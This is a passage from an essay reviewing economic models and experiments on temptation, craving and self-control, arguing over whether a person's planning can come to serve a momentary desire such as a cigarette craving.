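Decisions about the future are much easier for her. She will choose two extra units the day after tomorrow over one tomorrow, because neither affects today and so the short-run self is indifferent. But she may choose one unit now over two tomorrow, because waiting takes self-control. For the same reason, she can limit her later spending in advance without using self-control. Fudenberg and Levine imagine someone who goes to the bank and later to a nightclub. There is nothing to consume at the bank, so she withdraws exactly what she wants to spend that evening, and at the club she spends all of it without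 needing restraint. If she knows the club has a cash machine with a $300 limit, she takes $300 less with her, provided she meant to spend at least that much.

Limiting the cash she withdraws at the bank works because no part of her is planning there for what her short-run self will want at the nightclub. A person already excited about the evening might withdraw extra. Fudenberg and Levine exclude this by making the short-run selves "completely myopic", so their model, too, assumes that planning belongs to one self.

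How much this assumption excludes depends on the length of a period. If each step of the smoker's trip to the petrol station fills a period, the first step brings no pleasure, so the short-run self doesn't care whether he takes it, and the long-run self needs almost no self-control to keep him at home. If the whole trip fits into one period, the cigarette is a current pleasure and he needs self-control to resist it. It seems strange that the prediction should depend on whether a period lasts a minute or an evening. Fudenberg and Levine (2012) themselves identified a closely related fault in *Timing and Self-Control*. The standard model is too sensitive to the timing of decisions and to extra periods in which nothing happens. The problem disappears if the impatient self cares about the near future as well as the present. Future consumption can then tempt it, which loosens the ownership assumption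 considerably.

The model also doesn't require the temptation to be the planner's own, because a planner who finds a temptation hard to restrain chooses exactly as if she partly shared it. Present pleasure minus the penalty for self-control is *u* − *γ*[*u*(best) − *u*], which equals (1 + *γ*)*u* − *γu*(best). Once the available options are fixed, *u*(best) is constant, so the penalty affects her choice in the same way as raising the weight on present pleasure from 1 to 1 + *γ*. The *u*(best) term matters earlier, when she is deciding which options to make available.

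Fudenberg and Levine offer some evidence from brain scans that impulsive and planned behaviour involve different systems. *Neuroeconomics* (Loewenstein, Rick and Cohen, 2008) reviews the main experiments. In one, McClure and colleagues had people choose between a smaller gift certificate soon and a larger one up to six weeks later. Limbic areas, which are involved in emotion, were more active when one of the certificates was available that day, while frontal and parietal areas were active for every choice. McClure's team found the same pattern in thirsty people choosing between a little juice or water now and more up to twenty minutes later. Glimcher and colleagues did not find this pattern, although their participants also did not show the usual switch towards patience when both rewards were distant.

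Even if McClure and colleagues are right, their finding is about how the brain values rewards. The participants chose between two offers and didn't have to work out how to get either, so the experiments can't show which motives planning can serve. If there were separate planners, I would have expected little activity in the frontal areas when people took the immediate reward, but a scan of such a simple choice is weak evidence on that too.

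### Hot modes and strong feelings

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the idea that addicts often use drugs by mistake. Experience makes them more sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, but they understand this and try to manage it. A person starts each period in a cold mode and chooses how to spend it, for example by going to a party or staying in. A cue may then switch her into a hot mode, in which she always uses the substance, whatever she would prefer on reflection. If one leaves out deliberate use in the cold mode, a simplified version of the model is

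*W*(*s*) = max<sub>a</sub> { *u*(*a*) + *p*(*a*, *s*)[*b* + *δW*(*s*<sup>+</sup>)] + [1 − *p*(*a*, *s*)]*δW*(*s*<sup>−</sup>) }.

*W*(*s*) is how well she can expect to do when her addiction has strength *s*. She chooses an activity *a*, which she enjoys by an amount *u*(*a*) and which leads to the hot mode with probability *p*(*a*, *s*). The immediate benefit of using is *b*. The strength of her addiction rises to *s*<sup>+</sup> if she uses and falls to *s*<sup>−</sup> if she doesn't.

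The agent plans only when choosing *a*. Suppose a drinker has a 40 percent chance of entering the hot mode if she walks home past the pub and a 10 percent chance if she takes a longer road, and that a lapse lowers her utility by 5, including its effect on her addiction. The longer road cuts her expected loss from 2 to 0.5, so she should take it if the extra walk lowers her utility by less than 1.5.

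Some use in the full model is deliberate. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) describes addictive consumption as sometimes rational and sometimes a mistake that occurs without any change in the person's preferences. An early draft, *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), explains that a cue leads the brain to form an incomplete picture of the decision. On the capture account, by contrast, the picture can be complete and accurate, and the change is in how much weight the person gives the cigarette.

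The hot mode contains no search for means, which makes it look like suppression. Yet a person in the hot mode always gets the drug. That is reasonable for a drinker standing at the bar, but a heroin user with none at home, like Charlie T, has to go out and find some, and the model doesn't explain how he does it. Loewenstein quotes the addiction researcher Goldstein, who wrote that a decision to use always comes before a relapse. This fits badly with a mode in which the person decides nothing. Fudenberg and Levine remark that their model would be closer to this one if some acts of self-control were infinitely costly.

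Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2004), in *Animal Spirits*, have no such switch. Behaviour in their model comes from an interaction between a *deliberative system*, which assesses options in the light of broad goals, and an *affective system*, which covers emotions and drives. In the version that Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2007), in *The Heat of the Moment*, present, the affective system acts first and responds mainly to short-term outcomes. The deliberative system considers both the short and the long term, and can moderate the first response through willpower. One simple way to express this is to have the person choose the option *x* that maximizes

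*U*(*x*) − *h*[*M*(best) − *M*(*x*)],

where *U* is the deliberative value of an option, *M* is its emotional pull, *M*(best) is the pull of the most attractive option, and *h* is how hard it is to use willpower. Say that cake has a deliberative value of 3 and a pull of 10, while fruit has a value of 6 and a pull of 2. When *h* is 0.2, fruit scores 4.4 against 3 for cake, so the diner chooses fruit. When she is tired and *h* has risen to 0.5, fruit scores only 2 and she has the cake.

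Here too *M*(best) is fixed for a given menu, so she maximizes the weighted sum *U* + *hM*. Whether the model implies ownership or capture depends on what can raise *M*. If only the sight or smell of a cigarette can raise it, the smoker's trip has no emotional pull until he reaches the counter. If the thought of a cigarette at the end of the trip is enough, the affective system will favour the first step as well as the last. Describing the system as responsive to short-term outcomes doesn't settle which is true, because a cigarette twenty minutes away is also a short-term outcome.

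### Letting the craving use the planner

The model of temptation that behavioural economists use most often doesn't reserve foresight for a patient self. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, set it out as

*U* = *u*<sub>0</sub> + *β*(*δu*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*<sup>2</sup>*u*<sub>2</sub> + *δ*<sup>3</sup>*u*<sub>3</sub> + …),

where *u*<sub>0</sub> is utility now and *β*, which is below 1, reduces everything later by the same proportion. Suppose *δ* is 1, *β* is 0.5, and going to the gym costs 4 in effort on the day and brings 6 in health afterwards. Going today is worth −4 + 0.5 × 6 = −1, so the person takes a nap. Going tomorrow is worth 0.5 × (−4 + 6) = 1, so she would happily sign up for it. Each day's self can see the whole future and plan for whatever it wants. That is close to capture, except that only the passage of time changes what she wants, and a poster or a missed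 lunch has no effect.

*A foundation for cue-triggered behavior* presents a model with a hot self and a cold self, in which a cue gives the hot self more weight at the moment of choice. Hot motives needn't be selfish. In one of the paper's examples, a picture of a starving child makes someone want to donate.

To get a model of capture, one can let the weights depend on context and apply them to whole plans. Let *V*<sub>S</sub> be what the predicted outcome of a plan is worth to a short-horizon motive, here a craving for a cigarette, and let *V*<sub>L</sub> be what it is worth to a far-sighted motive, here the wish to be healthy. In context *x*, the planner picks the plan that maximizes

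*w*<sub>S</sub>(*x*)*V*<sub>S</sub> + *w*<sub>L</sub>(*x*)*V*<sub>L</sub>,

where the weights *w*<sub>S</sub> and *w*<sub>L</sub> add up to 1. The same planner makes the predictions whatever the weights are. Such an arrangement is possible to build, since there are neural networks that compute values for goals that can change.

Now suppose the smoker is three steps from a cigarette. He has to take some cash from the drawer, walk to the petrol station and buy a packet. The result is worth +10 to the craving, after allowing for the wait, and −12 to his health. Staying at home scores 0. In a cold state his weights are 0.2 on the craving and 0.8 on health, and the trip scores

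0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 12 = −7.6,

so he stays in. In a hot state the weights are the other way round, and the trip scores

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6,

so he goes. He knows the way to the petrol station equally well in both states, and has the same beliefs about what smoking does to his lungs. The decision flips when the weight on the craving passes 6/11, or about 0.55.

If the craving took account of only one step ahead, it would produce no plan, because after one step he is standing at the drawer with cash in his hand and no cigarette, which has no value to the craving. His health motive still counts the −12 at the end, so even with hot weights the trip scores 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 12 = −2.4. Ownership and capture therefore differ only in the value that the craving gives to the first step of the trip. Suppression instead changes the planner's own reach. If a hot state cut that reach to two steps,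 the planner could not consider the trip or any other three-step plan, including one for tomorrow's meeting.

Like the economists' models, this model assumes that planning serves the active motive. It applies all three steps of planning to the craving, but the mathematics is no evidence that this happens with real cravings. The model also can't be used to distinguish a change in the smoker's weights from a change in his wants. If his weights stayed at their cold values but the craving's value for the cigarette rose to 50, the trip would score 0.2 × 50 − 9.6 = 0.4 and he would still go. This makes little difference to whether planning serves the active motive, since he needs the same three-step plan in both cases.

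### Locking the money away

While still in a cold state, the smoker could ask a friend to lock up his money for the evening. Suppose that arranging this is a loss of 1 to him, and that he correctly expects a craving with probability 0.5. Without the lock, he will go to the petrol station if the craving comes, which is a loss of 7.6 by his present weights. A lock that nobody can open therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 7.6 = 3.8, so arranging it leaves him 2.8 better off on average.

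He could underestimate how likely the craving is. If he puts the probability at 0.1, the lock seems to save only 0.76, so he refuses to pay 1 for it and then faces the craving unprotected half the time. With these numbers, he buys the lock only if he thinks the probability is above about 0.13. Ericson and Laibson describe a similar failure in people who prefer to nap today and wrongly expect to be fully patient tomorrow. They see no reason to commit themselves because they think they will go to the gym anyway.

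The lock might also be too weak. If undoing it lowers the hot planner's score by 2, the cigarette is still worth the trip, which scores 5.6. The smoker opens the lock and goes to the petrol station, and the 1 he gave up to set the lock is wasted. A cold planner who foresaw this wouldn't have set it. The lock works only if undoing it lowers the score by more than 5.6, and even that may not be enough if the cold planner has underestimated the craving. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the trip scores 7.8, so a lock that lowers the score by 6 would also fail.

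Capture thus removes the far-sighted motive's advantage within a moment, but that motive keeps an advantage across moments because only the cold planner has a reason to prepare for a different state. The size of the remaining advantage depends on how accurately the smoker forecasts his hot states and how hard his precautions are to undo. In the example it is at most 2.8, and it disappears if he gets the probability badly wrong or if the lock is flimsy.

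A planner that serves the craving can also make precautions easier to undo. A lock protects him only as well as the easiest way round it that he can find, and he will be looking for one. Suppose breaking open a steel box has a disutility of 9, but borrowing ten pounds from his neighbour has a disutility of only 2, from embarrassment. He will borrow the money, so the effective deterrent is 2, however strong the box is. Shefrin and Thaler make the same point about borrowing against an annuity, but here the planner can find the loan on the craving's behalf.

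Under ownership he wouldn't need the lock, since a craving that can plan only one step ahead would never have led him to the drawer. So people who pay to put obstacles in front of temptations that are already several steps away apparently expect their cravings to plan. Paying for a lock doesn't quite prove this, because in some models resisting is unpleasant even when it succeeds. Ericson and Laibson describe a person who would go to the gym in any case but still pays to remove the option of a nap, so that she won't have to resist it. They also note that people seldom buy pure commitment and usually won't pay much for it. This could mean that cravings plan poorly, but the capture model also predicts it for people who underestimate their cravings or expect to find a way around the lock.

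## Experiments on choosing for a later self in a different state

A smoker who asks a friend to lock up his money has to guess, while calm, how badly he will want a cigarette that evening. Psychologists and economists have measured such guesses by asking people in one state to choose for a time when they will be in another. In some experiments, hungry people choose for a time when they will be full, which helps show whether a drive can affect choices about next week as well as the next few minutes.

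### Loewenstein's account

Most of this work tests ideas from Loewenstein's 1996 paper. The paper describes the empathy gap, which affects both forecasts and memories, and how a visceral state crowds out other goals as it gets stronger. Loewenstein divided the account into seven propositions, which he called tentative although each had some evidence behind it.

He wrote that, at the extreme, people will give up almost any amount of other goods for a little of what they crave. His evidence includes reports from cocaine users that food, sleep, money and even survival stop mattering to them during a binge.

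Loewenstein's account competes with Ainslie's hyperbolic one, in which a reward becomes tempting because it is close in time. Loewenstein argues that closeness in time matters only when it arouses an appetite, which a sight or a smell can also do. He points to experiments in which the psychologist Walter Mischel offered children a poor prize now or a better one if they could wait. The children found waiting harder when they could see either prize. If they had only been weighing now against later, seeing the better prize should have helped them. A photograph of it did help, perhaps because it reminded them of the benefit without making them hungrier.

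He supports the claim about forecasts with a study of childbirth by Christensen-Szalanski (1984). A majority of the pregnant women wanted to avoid anaesthesia, but most of them changed their minds once labour began. None changed their minds before labour, although a hyperbolic curve predicts that some would have wavered as the pain came closer. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so experience had not made their forecasts much better.

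Poor memory may be one reason. When Morley (1993) asked people about a pain they had once had, 41 percent could not recall the sensation at all. The rest remembered something about it, but nobody could feel it again by thinking about it. Gold (1994) tested safer-sex advice for gay men, and the results suggest that deliberate remembering can help. He had one group recall an occasion when they had taken a risk and re-examine the excuses they had made. Later, 17 percent of this group had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 41 percent of men who saw posters and 42 percent of a control group.

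Loewenstein noticed that the empathy gap can make commitment either more or less likely. Someone who is wide awake at bedtime does not feel the misery of getting up, so he doesn't mind putting the alarm clock across the room. But he may fail to predict that he will switch it off and go back to sleep, in which case he sees no need to move it.

One of Loewenstein's seven propositions is that hot states influence decisions about a later time, when the state will have passed. For example, a hungry shopper buys too many groceries, and a person with flu cancels appointments for days when she will be well. Loewenstein thought this effect was probably minor.

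### Snacks for next week

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered a free snack to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to be delivered in a week at a stated time of day. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were crisps, nuts, Mars bars and Snickers. Some people chose straight after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The delivery would also come at one of those two times, which gave four groups of 50. A week later the researchers came back and asked what each person wanted at that moment, without mentioning the earlier choice.

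| When choosing | At delivery | Chose unhealthy a week ahead | Took unhealthy on the day (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The figures in the last column follow from the rates at which people in each group switched.

People did allow for how hungry they would be. Expecting to be hungry at delivery raised the share of unhealthy choices by 30 percentage points among people who were full and by 34 among people who were hungry. But being hungry while choosing also raised the share by around 20 points, even though that hunger would be gone within hours. Read and van Leeuwen did not find that the first effect was significantly larger than the second. The effect of current hunger was larger than the minor influence Loewenstein had expected.

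When the snacks arrived, about 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit took something unhealthy. Only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Bad forecasts of hunger can't explain all of this. In the group that was hungry both times, 11 people had asked for fruit when they were about as hungry as they would be a week later, and nine of them still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They know how strong the desire is, but they demand from their later selves a restraint they won't show now.

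The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers used time of day as a proxy for hunger, which they did not measure. Some people may like fruit after lunch and chocolate at half past four for reasons other than hunger. Even so, some passing state seems to have influenced what participants ordered for the following week.

### Arousal, cigarettes and opioids

Ariely and Loewenstein (2006), in *The Heat of the Moment: The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Decision Making*, studied a much stronger state in a much smaller sample. They recruited 35 male students at Berkeley, and the main comparison uses the 24 who answered the same questions both when aroused and when not. The men worked alone at home on a laptop, and in the aroused condition they could answer only while they rated their arousal at 75 or more out of 100. They answered on a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes).

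Arousal made them more willing to tell a woman they loved her in order to have sex (51, up from 30) and to keep trying after she had said no (45, up from 20). It made them less likely to agree that they would always use a condom with a new partner whose history they didn't know (69, down from 88). Yet they were about as sure as before that withdrawal can lead to pregnancy (92 both times) and that a good friend could give them a disease (86 and 89).

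The capture account would predict this pattern. The men's beliefs about cause and effect stayed the same, while the weight they gave to different outcomes changed. Some of the items even described means to an end, such as taking a date to an expensive restaurant. But the researchers had come up with these means, and the men only had to say whether they would use them, so a man who could no longer plan anything might still have answered yes.

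Ariely and Loewenstein also point out that they observed no behaviour. Arousal might have made the men more candid without changing what they wanted, but then the embarrassing questions should have shown larger effects than the innocent ones, and they didn't. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the aroused or the calm answers better predicted what the men would do. Twelve of the men answered while calm, then aroused, then calm again, and their two sets of calm answers did not differ significantly. This fits Loewenstein's idea that people soon forget the force of a hot state, but a comparison of twelve people could easily miss a modest change.

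The thesis *Love on the Brain* describes an attempt to replicate the result with 91 men and women, using explicit video clips and imaginary romantic scenarios. Arousal again affected their sexual decisions, but less than in the original experiment, so the original figures are probably too high for people in general. More impulsive people reported riskier decisions.

*Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers* (Sayette et al., 2008) reports an experiment with 98 smokers. The "hot" group predicted, while craving, how much they would value smoking at a second session in which they would be craving again. The "cold" group made the same predictions when their craving was low, and a third group attended only a high-craving session. The cold group underestimated how much they would value smoking at the second session, and the hot group did not. According to the University of Pittsburgh's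 *Trouble Quitting?*, nearly half of the cold group later wanted more money to delay smoking than they had first asked for, compared with a quarter of the hot group.

Badger and colleagues (2007) studied 13 people who were taking buprenorphine, a substitute for heroin. Jarrett (2007), in *Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving*, reports that the patients made real choices between cash and an extra dose in five days' time, when their next regular dose would be overdue. The median patient valued the extra dose at $35 just after a dose. Just before a dose, when they were craving, the median patient valued it at $60, and valued an immediate extra dose at $75. Despite their long experience of craving, the patients still seem to have undervalued relief from it when they were comfortable. The exact medians are unreliable because the sample was so small.

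Later work with methadone patients supports the narrower claim that craving raises the value of drugs in particular. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, patients bid money for various items. They generally bid less for items they associated with drugs, but the difference shrank when they were craving more.

### How far the impatience spreads

Loewenstein expected a drive to make people impatient only about things that would satisfy it. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested the same people when they were hungry and when they were not. Hunger made them much more impatient for food, and the effect on other rewards was about a quarter as large. Giordano, Bickel and colleagues found in 2002 that mild deprivation made 13 buprenorphine patients discount both heroin and money more steeply. Their team included most of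 the researchers on the later buprenorphine study, and the 13 patients may well be the same people. If so, the two results are not independent.

The evidence from smokers is weak. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a 2022 review, lists experiments in which people chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones after hours without a cigarette. Field and colleagues tested 30 smokers and found moderate increases in impatience for both imaginary money and imaginary cigarettes. Yi and Landes tested 28 and found an increase for imaginary money, but no reliable change for cigarettes or for money they might actually receive. This pattern is almost the reverse of Loewenstein's prediction. Heckman and colleagues tested 128 people and found an effect of only 0.09 standard deviations.

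Even if a drive made people much more impatient about everything, that would not clearly favour the suppression account. Choosing between £10 today and £15 in a month takes hardly any planning, so the result would not show whether people had become worse at planning or had come to care less about next month.

### A wrong forecast or a different motive

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the idea of an empathy gap into a formula. They assume that people exaggerate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be what someone gets from consuming *c* in state *s*. If she is now in state *s*′, her prediction is

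*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − *α*)*u*(*c*, *s*) + *αu*(*c*, *s*′),

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. At 0 she predicts perfectly, and at 1 she assumes that she will always feel as she does now.

Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 10 to an office worker when she is hungry and 2 when she is full, while an apple is worth 5 either way. One afternoon, while hungry, she orders a snack to arrive just after lunch on a day next week, when she will be full. If *α* is 0.5, she predicts that the chocolate will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so she orders it instead of the apple. When it arrives, it is worth only 2 to her, which is 3 less than the apple would have been. She would have ordered the apple if *α* had been below 0.375.

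The Amsterdam figures allow a very rough estimate of *α*. In Read and van Leeuwen's analysis, hunger at the time of choosing added about 19 percentage points to the share of unhealthy choices, and hunger at delivery added about 32. If that share rises in proportion to how good people expect the unhealthy snack to be, *α* is 19/(19 + 32), or about 0.37.

Shard theory explains the same result without the error in self-prediction that the first explanation assumes. The hungry worker may know that she will be full next week and won't care much for chocolate. On this account, hunger has activated her food shards while she is choosing, so they affect her choice, whereas after lunch they would have been inactive. Her choice therefore serves the motive that is active when she chooses, even if her model of her later self is accurate.

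Read and van Leeuwen recorded only choices, so their results can't separate projection bias from the shard reading. A better experiment would also ask people to forecast what they will want when the snack arrives, and pay them for being right. If projection bias is the whole explanation, hunger will distort the forecast as well as the choice, and showing the worker a record of what she has eaten after lunch in previous weeks should make her choose as she would when full. If the shard reading is correct, she will forecast accurately and still order the chocolate. A hungry person might still talk herself into a forecast that suits her, and paying for accuracy would discourage this but might not prevent it.

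Some evidence suggests that people do mispredict how they would feel in a different state. Ariely and Loewenstein describe research in which people imagined being lost without food or water. Those who had just exercised, and were warm and thirsty, predicted more discomfort from thirst than those who were about to exercise. Nobody was choosing a drink, so the answers could not help satisfy anyone's thirst. This makes it hard to deny that some misprediction occurs.

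However, the snack data are weaker evidence for projection bias than they first appear. All four groups took more unhealthy food on the day than they had ordered. Among people who would be full at delivery, 44 percent of those who chose while hungry ordered something unhealthy, and about 82 percent took it. For those who chose while full, the figures were 26 and about 70 percent. If the orders were forecasts of what people would take, hunger made them slightly more accurate. Perhaps many of the full workers ordered the fruit because they thought they ought to eat it, not because they expected to take it. Both explanations could be partly right, and the experiment cannot show how much of the 20-point difference each accounts for.

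### Commitments made while hungry

Loewenstein argued that when one self tries to control another, it is almost always the far-sighted self controlling the short-sighted one. People put the alarm clock out of reach so that they will get up on time, but people who decide to sleep in rarely disable it so that they can sleep in again the next day. He concluded that the short-sighted "selves" in economic models represent only the pull of visceral states and are not coherent agents with their own plans, which is close to the ownership account.

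The Amsterdam workers are a partial exception, so their snack choices are more relevant here than the stronger effects of arousal or craving. The researchers had said they would bring each worker the snack he or she chose. As far as they knew, workers who were hungry when they chose a snack for after lunch were deciding what they would eat when full. In the last section's example of the locked money, the smoker acts first because he happens to be calm when he makes his arrangements. But people also shop for the week, sign contracts and get engaged in hot states, and Read and van Leeuwen mention marriages that fail because the couple could not imagine how they would feel once they had cooled down.

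How serious this is for the far-sighted side depends on what explains the hunger effect. A chocolate bar next week does nothing for today's hunger, so a motive concerned only with the next hour would give the worker no reason to choose it. Under projection bias, hunger can still be that kind of motive. The worker is trying to please her later self, which is a far-sighted aim, but hunger distorts her forecast of what that self will want. Under the shard reading, hunger makes her favour plans that contain chocolate, whatever the date. Hunger would then not strictly be a short-horizon motive, and the calm motives would lose much of the advantage of being the only ones that give her a reason to prepare.

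The buprenorphine patients gave up more money for a dose five days away when they were craving. But they would be short of the drug by then, so they were also sensibly planning for a need they expected. Cravings don't usually seem to affect choices about the distant future. Loewenstein observes that the theory of rational addiction, in which people become addicted with a realistic view of the consequences, implies that addicts should buy in bulk to save time and money, but he says they don't.

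The task took little planning, and no hungry worker had to think of a way to stop his later self from changing the order. As it turned out, the researchers let everyone choose again. So the experiment shows that a hot state can influence a decision about the future, but not whether a hungry person would work to prevent later changes to that decision.

### Commitment devices in the field

Trials of commitment devices address that question more closely, from the opposite side. Researchers offer people a way to restrict their own later choices, count how many accept, and test whether the restriction works.

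In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to offer 710 current or former customers an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, so the restriction was almost its only attraction, yet 202 people (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer, including those who declined it, than in a control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were especially likely to accept.

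Fewer people accepted when the temptation was a cigarette. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account in which they could deposit money for six months. They would then take a urine test for nicotine and lose the money to charity if they failed. Eleven percent signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. If the offer made no difference to people who refused it, the effect on those who accepted was about 27 points. Smokers could have passed the first test by stopping shortly before it, so the researchers tested them again without warning after a year and found that the difference remained.

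In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) ran a three-week experiment with 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, offering payment for arriving sober at a study office in the evening. The payments reduced daytime drinking and raised savings by about half. Some of the men could choose a flat payment instead. More than half of them chose to be paid for sobriety even when the flat payment equaled the most they could earn by being sober, and about a third did so when it was larger, which meant giving up money to make their own drinking costly.

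The number of people who accept a commitment device is poor evidence of how many expect to struggle with a craving. For *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that would penalize them for going too rarely, and also contracts that would penalize them for going too often. About half of the people who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. Few people can need protection from both temptations, so many must have been confused, or unsure what the contracts were worth to them. Whether people accepted had little to do with how inconsistent they were over time, or thought they were. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their inconsistency, demand for the contracts fell. The contracts did increase exercise, however.

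These trials also give little evidence about what people in a hot state would accept, because the researchers did not set out to compare offers made during a craving with offers made after it had passed. *Metacognitive deficits are associated with lower sensitivity to preference reversals*, a 2022 laboratory study of commitment in smokers, has a similar gap. The smokers could smoke freely beforehand and made choices about money, so the researchers were cautious about applying their results to people who are craving.

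How people get around a commitment device would be better evidence of planning than how many accept it. The Chennai drivers largely moved their drinking to later in the evening, after the breath test, and cut down only a little overall. They may have planned around the test to satisfy a craving, as the capture account predicts. Or they may have wanted this schedule all along, if they cared about being sober at work and saw no harm in drinking at night. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing when each man worked out the new schedule and which desire he had at that moment, which the experiments on choosing for a later self have not recorded.

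## Experiments on reasoning that serves the current desire

A rickshaw driver who wants a drink after promising to stay sober may look for a reason why tonight is all right, which is *justifying*, and may also work out how to get the drink, which is *planning the means*. He can succeed at either without the other, for example by getting the drink while admitting that he has no excuse. The capture account is mainly about planning the means, but experimenters have mostly studied justifying.

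Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, divide the path from desire to action into three stages. A person judges what it would be best to do, chooses what to pursue, and then selects actions to carry out that choice. Justification belongs to the first stage and planning the means mostly to the third, though she may need a rough plan earlier to know whether an option is possible.

Nordgren (2007), in *Thinking about Feeling*, tells a story about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, who struggled with opium for much of his life. After a heavy night, Coleridge would hire porters with strict orders to keep him out of the opium dens by force. As his craving grew, he hired other porters to scare off the first ones. If this happened, Coleridge thought of a means of getting around a serious obstacle while he was craving opium, which ownership can't easily explain. But the story is about a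 famous man and is suspiciously neat.

### Temptation in hot and cold states

Nordgren and Chou (2011), in *The Push and Pull of Temptation*, began with two sets of findings that seemed to conflict. Some researchers had found that temptation biases people's thinking towards giving in, and others that it prompts thoughts that help them resist. Van de Ven, Blanken and Zeelenberg (2018), in *Temptation-Based Reasoning*, describe an example of the second, in which people who badly wanted to lose weight overestimated the calories in tempting food, which made the food easier to ignore. Nordgren and Chou proposed that a person's visceral state determines which of the two happens.

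The Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation?* describes how Nordgren and Chou tested this. They recruited 49 male students in committed relationships. Some watched an erotic film, which put them in a hot (aroused) state, and the others watched a film of a fashion show. Nordgren and Chou then showed the men pictures of attractive women and observed how long they looked. A week later they repeated the procedure, but told the men that the women were incoming students, and so might be available. The aroused men looked for longer than before, while the calm men looked for less time.

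In another study, some of a group of 53 smokers had a cigarette just before the experiment, and the rest went without for three hours. They all rated the pleasure of smoking, then rated it again later when they had a choice between smoking at once and waiting 40 minutes to earn €3. Smokers who had just had a cigarette were more willing to wait. In the second rating, they rated smoking as less pleasurable than they had before, while the craving smokers rated it as more pleasurable.

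This is the most direct test of capture among experiments on temptation, because Nordgren and Chou looked for a reversal within a single process. If only far-sighted motives could direct a smoker's thinking, temptation should have led the craving smokers to rate cigarettes lower or left their ratings unchanged. If craving only weakened thinking, temptation should have changed their ratings less in either direction. Instead, temptation led the craving smokers to rate cigarettes more favorably, against their far-sighted motives.

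The smokers are better evidence that reasoning serves the current desire than the men with the pictures. The aroused men may have looked longer at attractive women because they didn't suppress an impulse that calm men hold back. Rating the pleasure of a cigarette takes a little more thought. Even so, the craving smokers may have been right, since a cigarette probably is more enjoyable after three hours without one. That doesn't explain why their ratings rose when the choice appeared, but the prospect of smoking within a minute may have strengthened the craving. In that case, the higher ratings could reflect a stronger desire without any reasoning to serve it.

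The result for the satisfied smokers has a similar weakness. They had just smoked, so they had little to resist, and the money would arrive within the hour. Their lower ratings served a wish for €3, which isn't a far-sighted motive in any demanding sense.

The samples were also small, with about 25 people in each group, so comparisons between groups can reliably detect only large differences, and the differences that reach significance tend to be overestimates. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. All the smokers could get a cigarette by asking, so none of them had to plan. Nordgren and Chou measured attention and liking, which affect what a person judges best, but not how well anyone worked out how to get it.

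Nordgren also said that desire "corrupts the cognitive processes" that would help a person to stop. This could mean that desire weakens those processes or that it makes them serve the desire, and only the second is capture. The reversal in the ratings suggests the second. There is also some evidence that hunger, at least, does not weaken reasoning in general. *Always Gamble on an Empty Stomach* reports that hungry people made more advantageous decisions, although most earlier work had linked hot states with impatience.

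### How good an excuse has to be

Nordgren and Chou describe what their smokers did as *motivated reasoning*, which is reasoning shaped by the conclusion the reasoner wants. The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), which argues that wanting to reach a particular conclusion affects which memories and beliefs come to mind and which rules people use to weigh the evidence. In one of Kunda's experiments, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who were not at risk from the disease.

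In Kunda's account, people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and they accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that might persuade a neutral observer. She gives the example of students who read that introverts are more successful. They wanted to be introverts, and they came to see themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have. But most had been extraverts to begin with, and they still thought of themselves as extraverts because they could remember too many times when they had been outgoing.

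This limit should make it hard for a smoker to conclude that cigarettes are harmless, but he can justify smoking without that conclusion. He can tell himself that one more cigarette tonight will make almost no difference to his lungs, which is close to true. A neutral observer who considered only tonight would have to agree, and would object only after hearing the same argument every night. Ainslie thinks this is why people look for reasons that make today an exception.

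A craving can often change a person's judgement without an argument. Dill and Holton imagine an alcoholic at a business dinner deciding whether to have another drink. If she attends to the taste of the gin and the pleasant looseness that follows, she will judge that she should have it. If she attends to the client across the table and what he will think of her, she will order soda water. All of these considerations are true, and the craving affects her judgement just by drawing her attention to some of them. Kunda's limit does little to prevent this, since it applies to conclusions that lack support, and both of her possible conclusions have some support.

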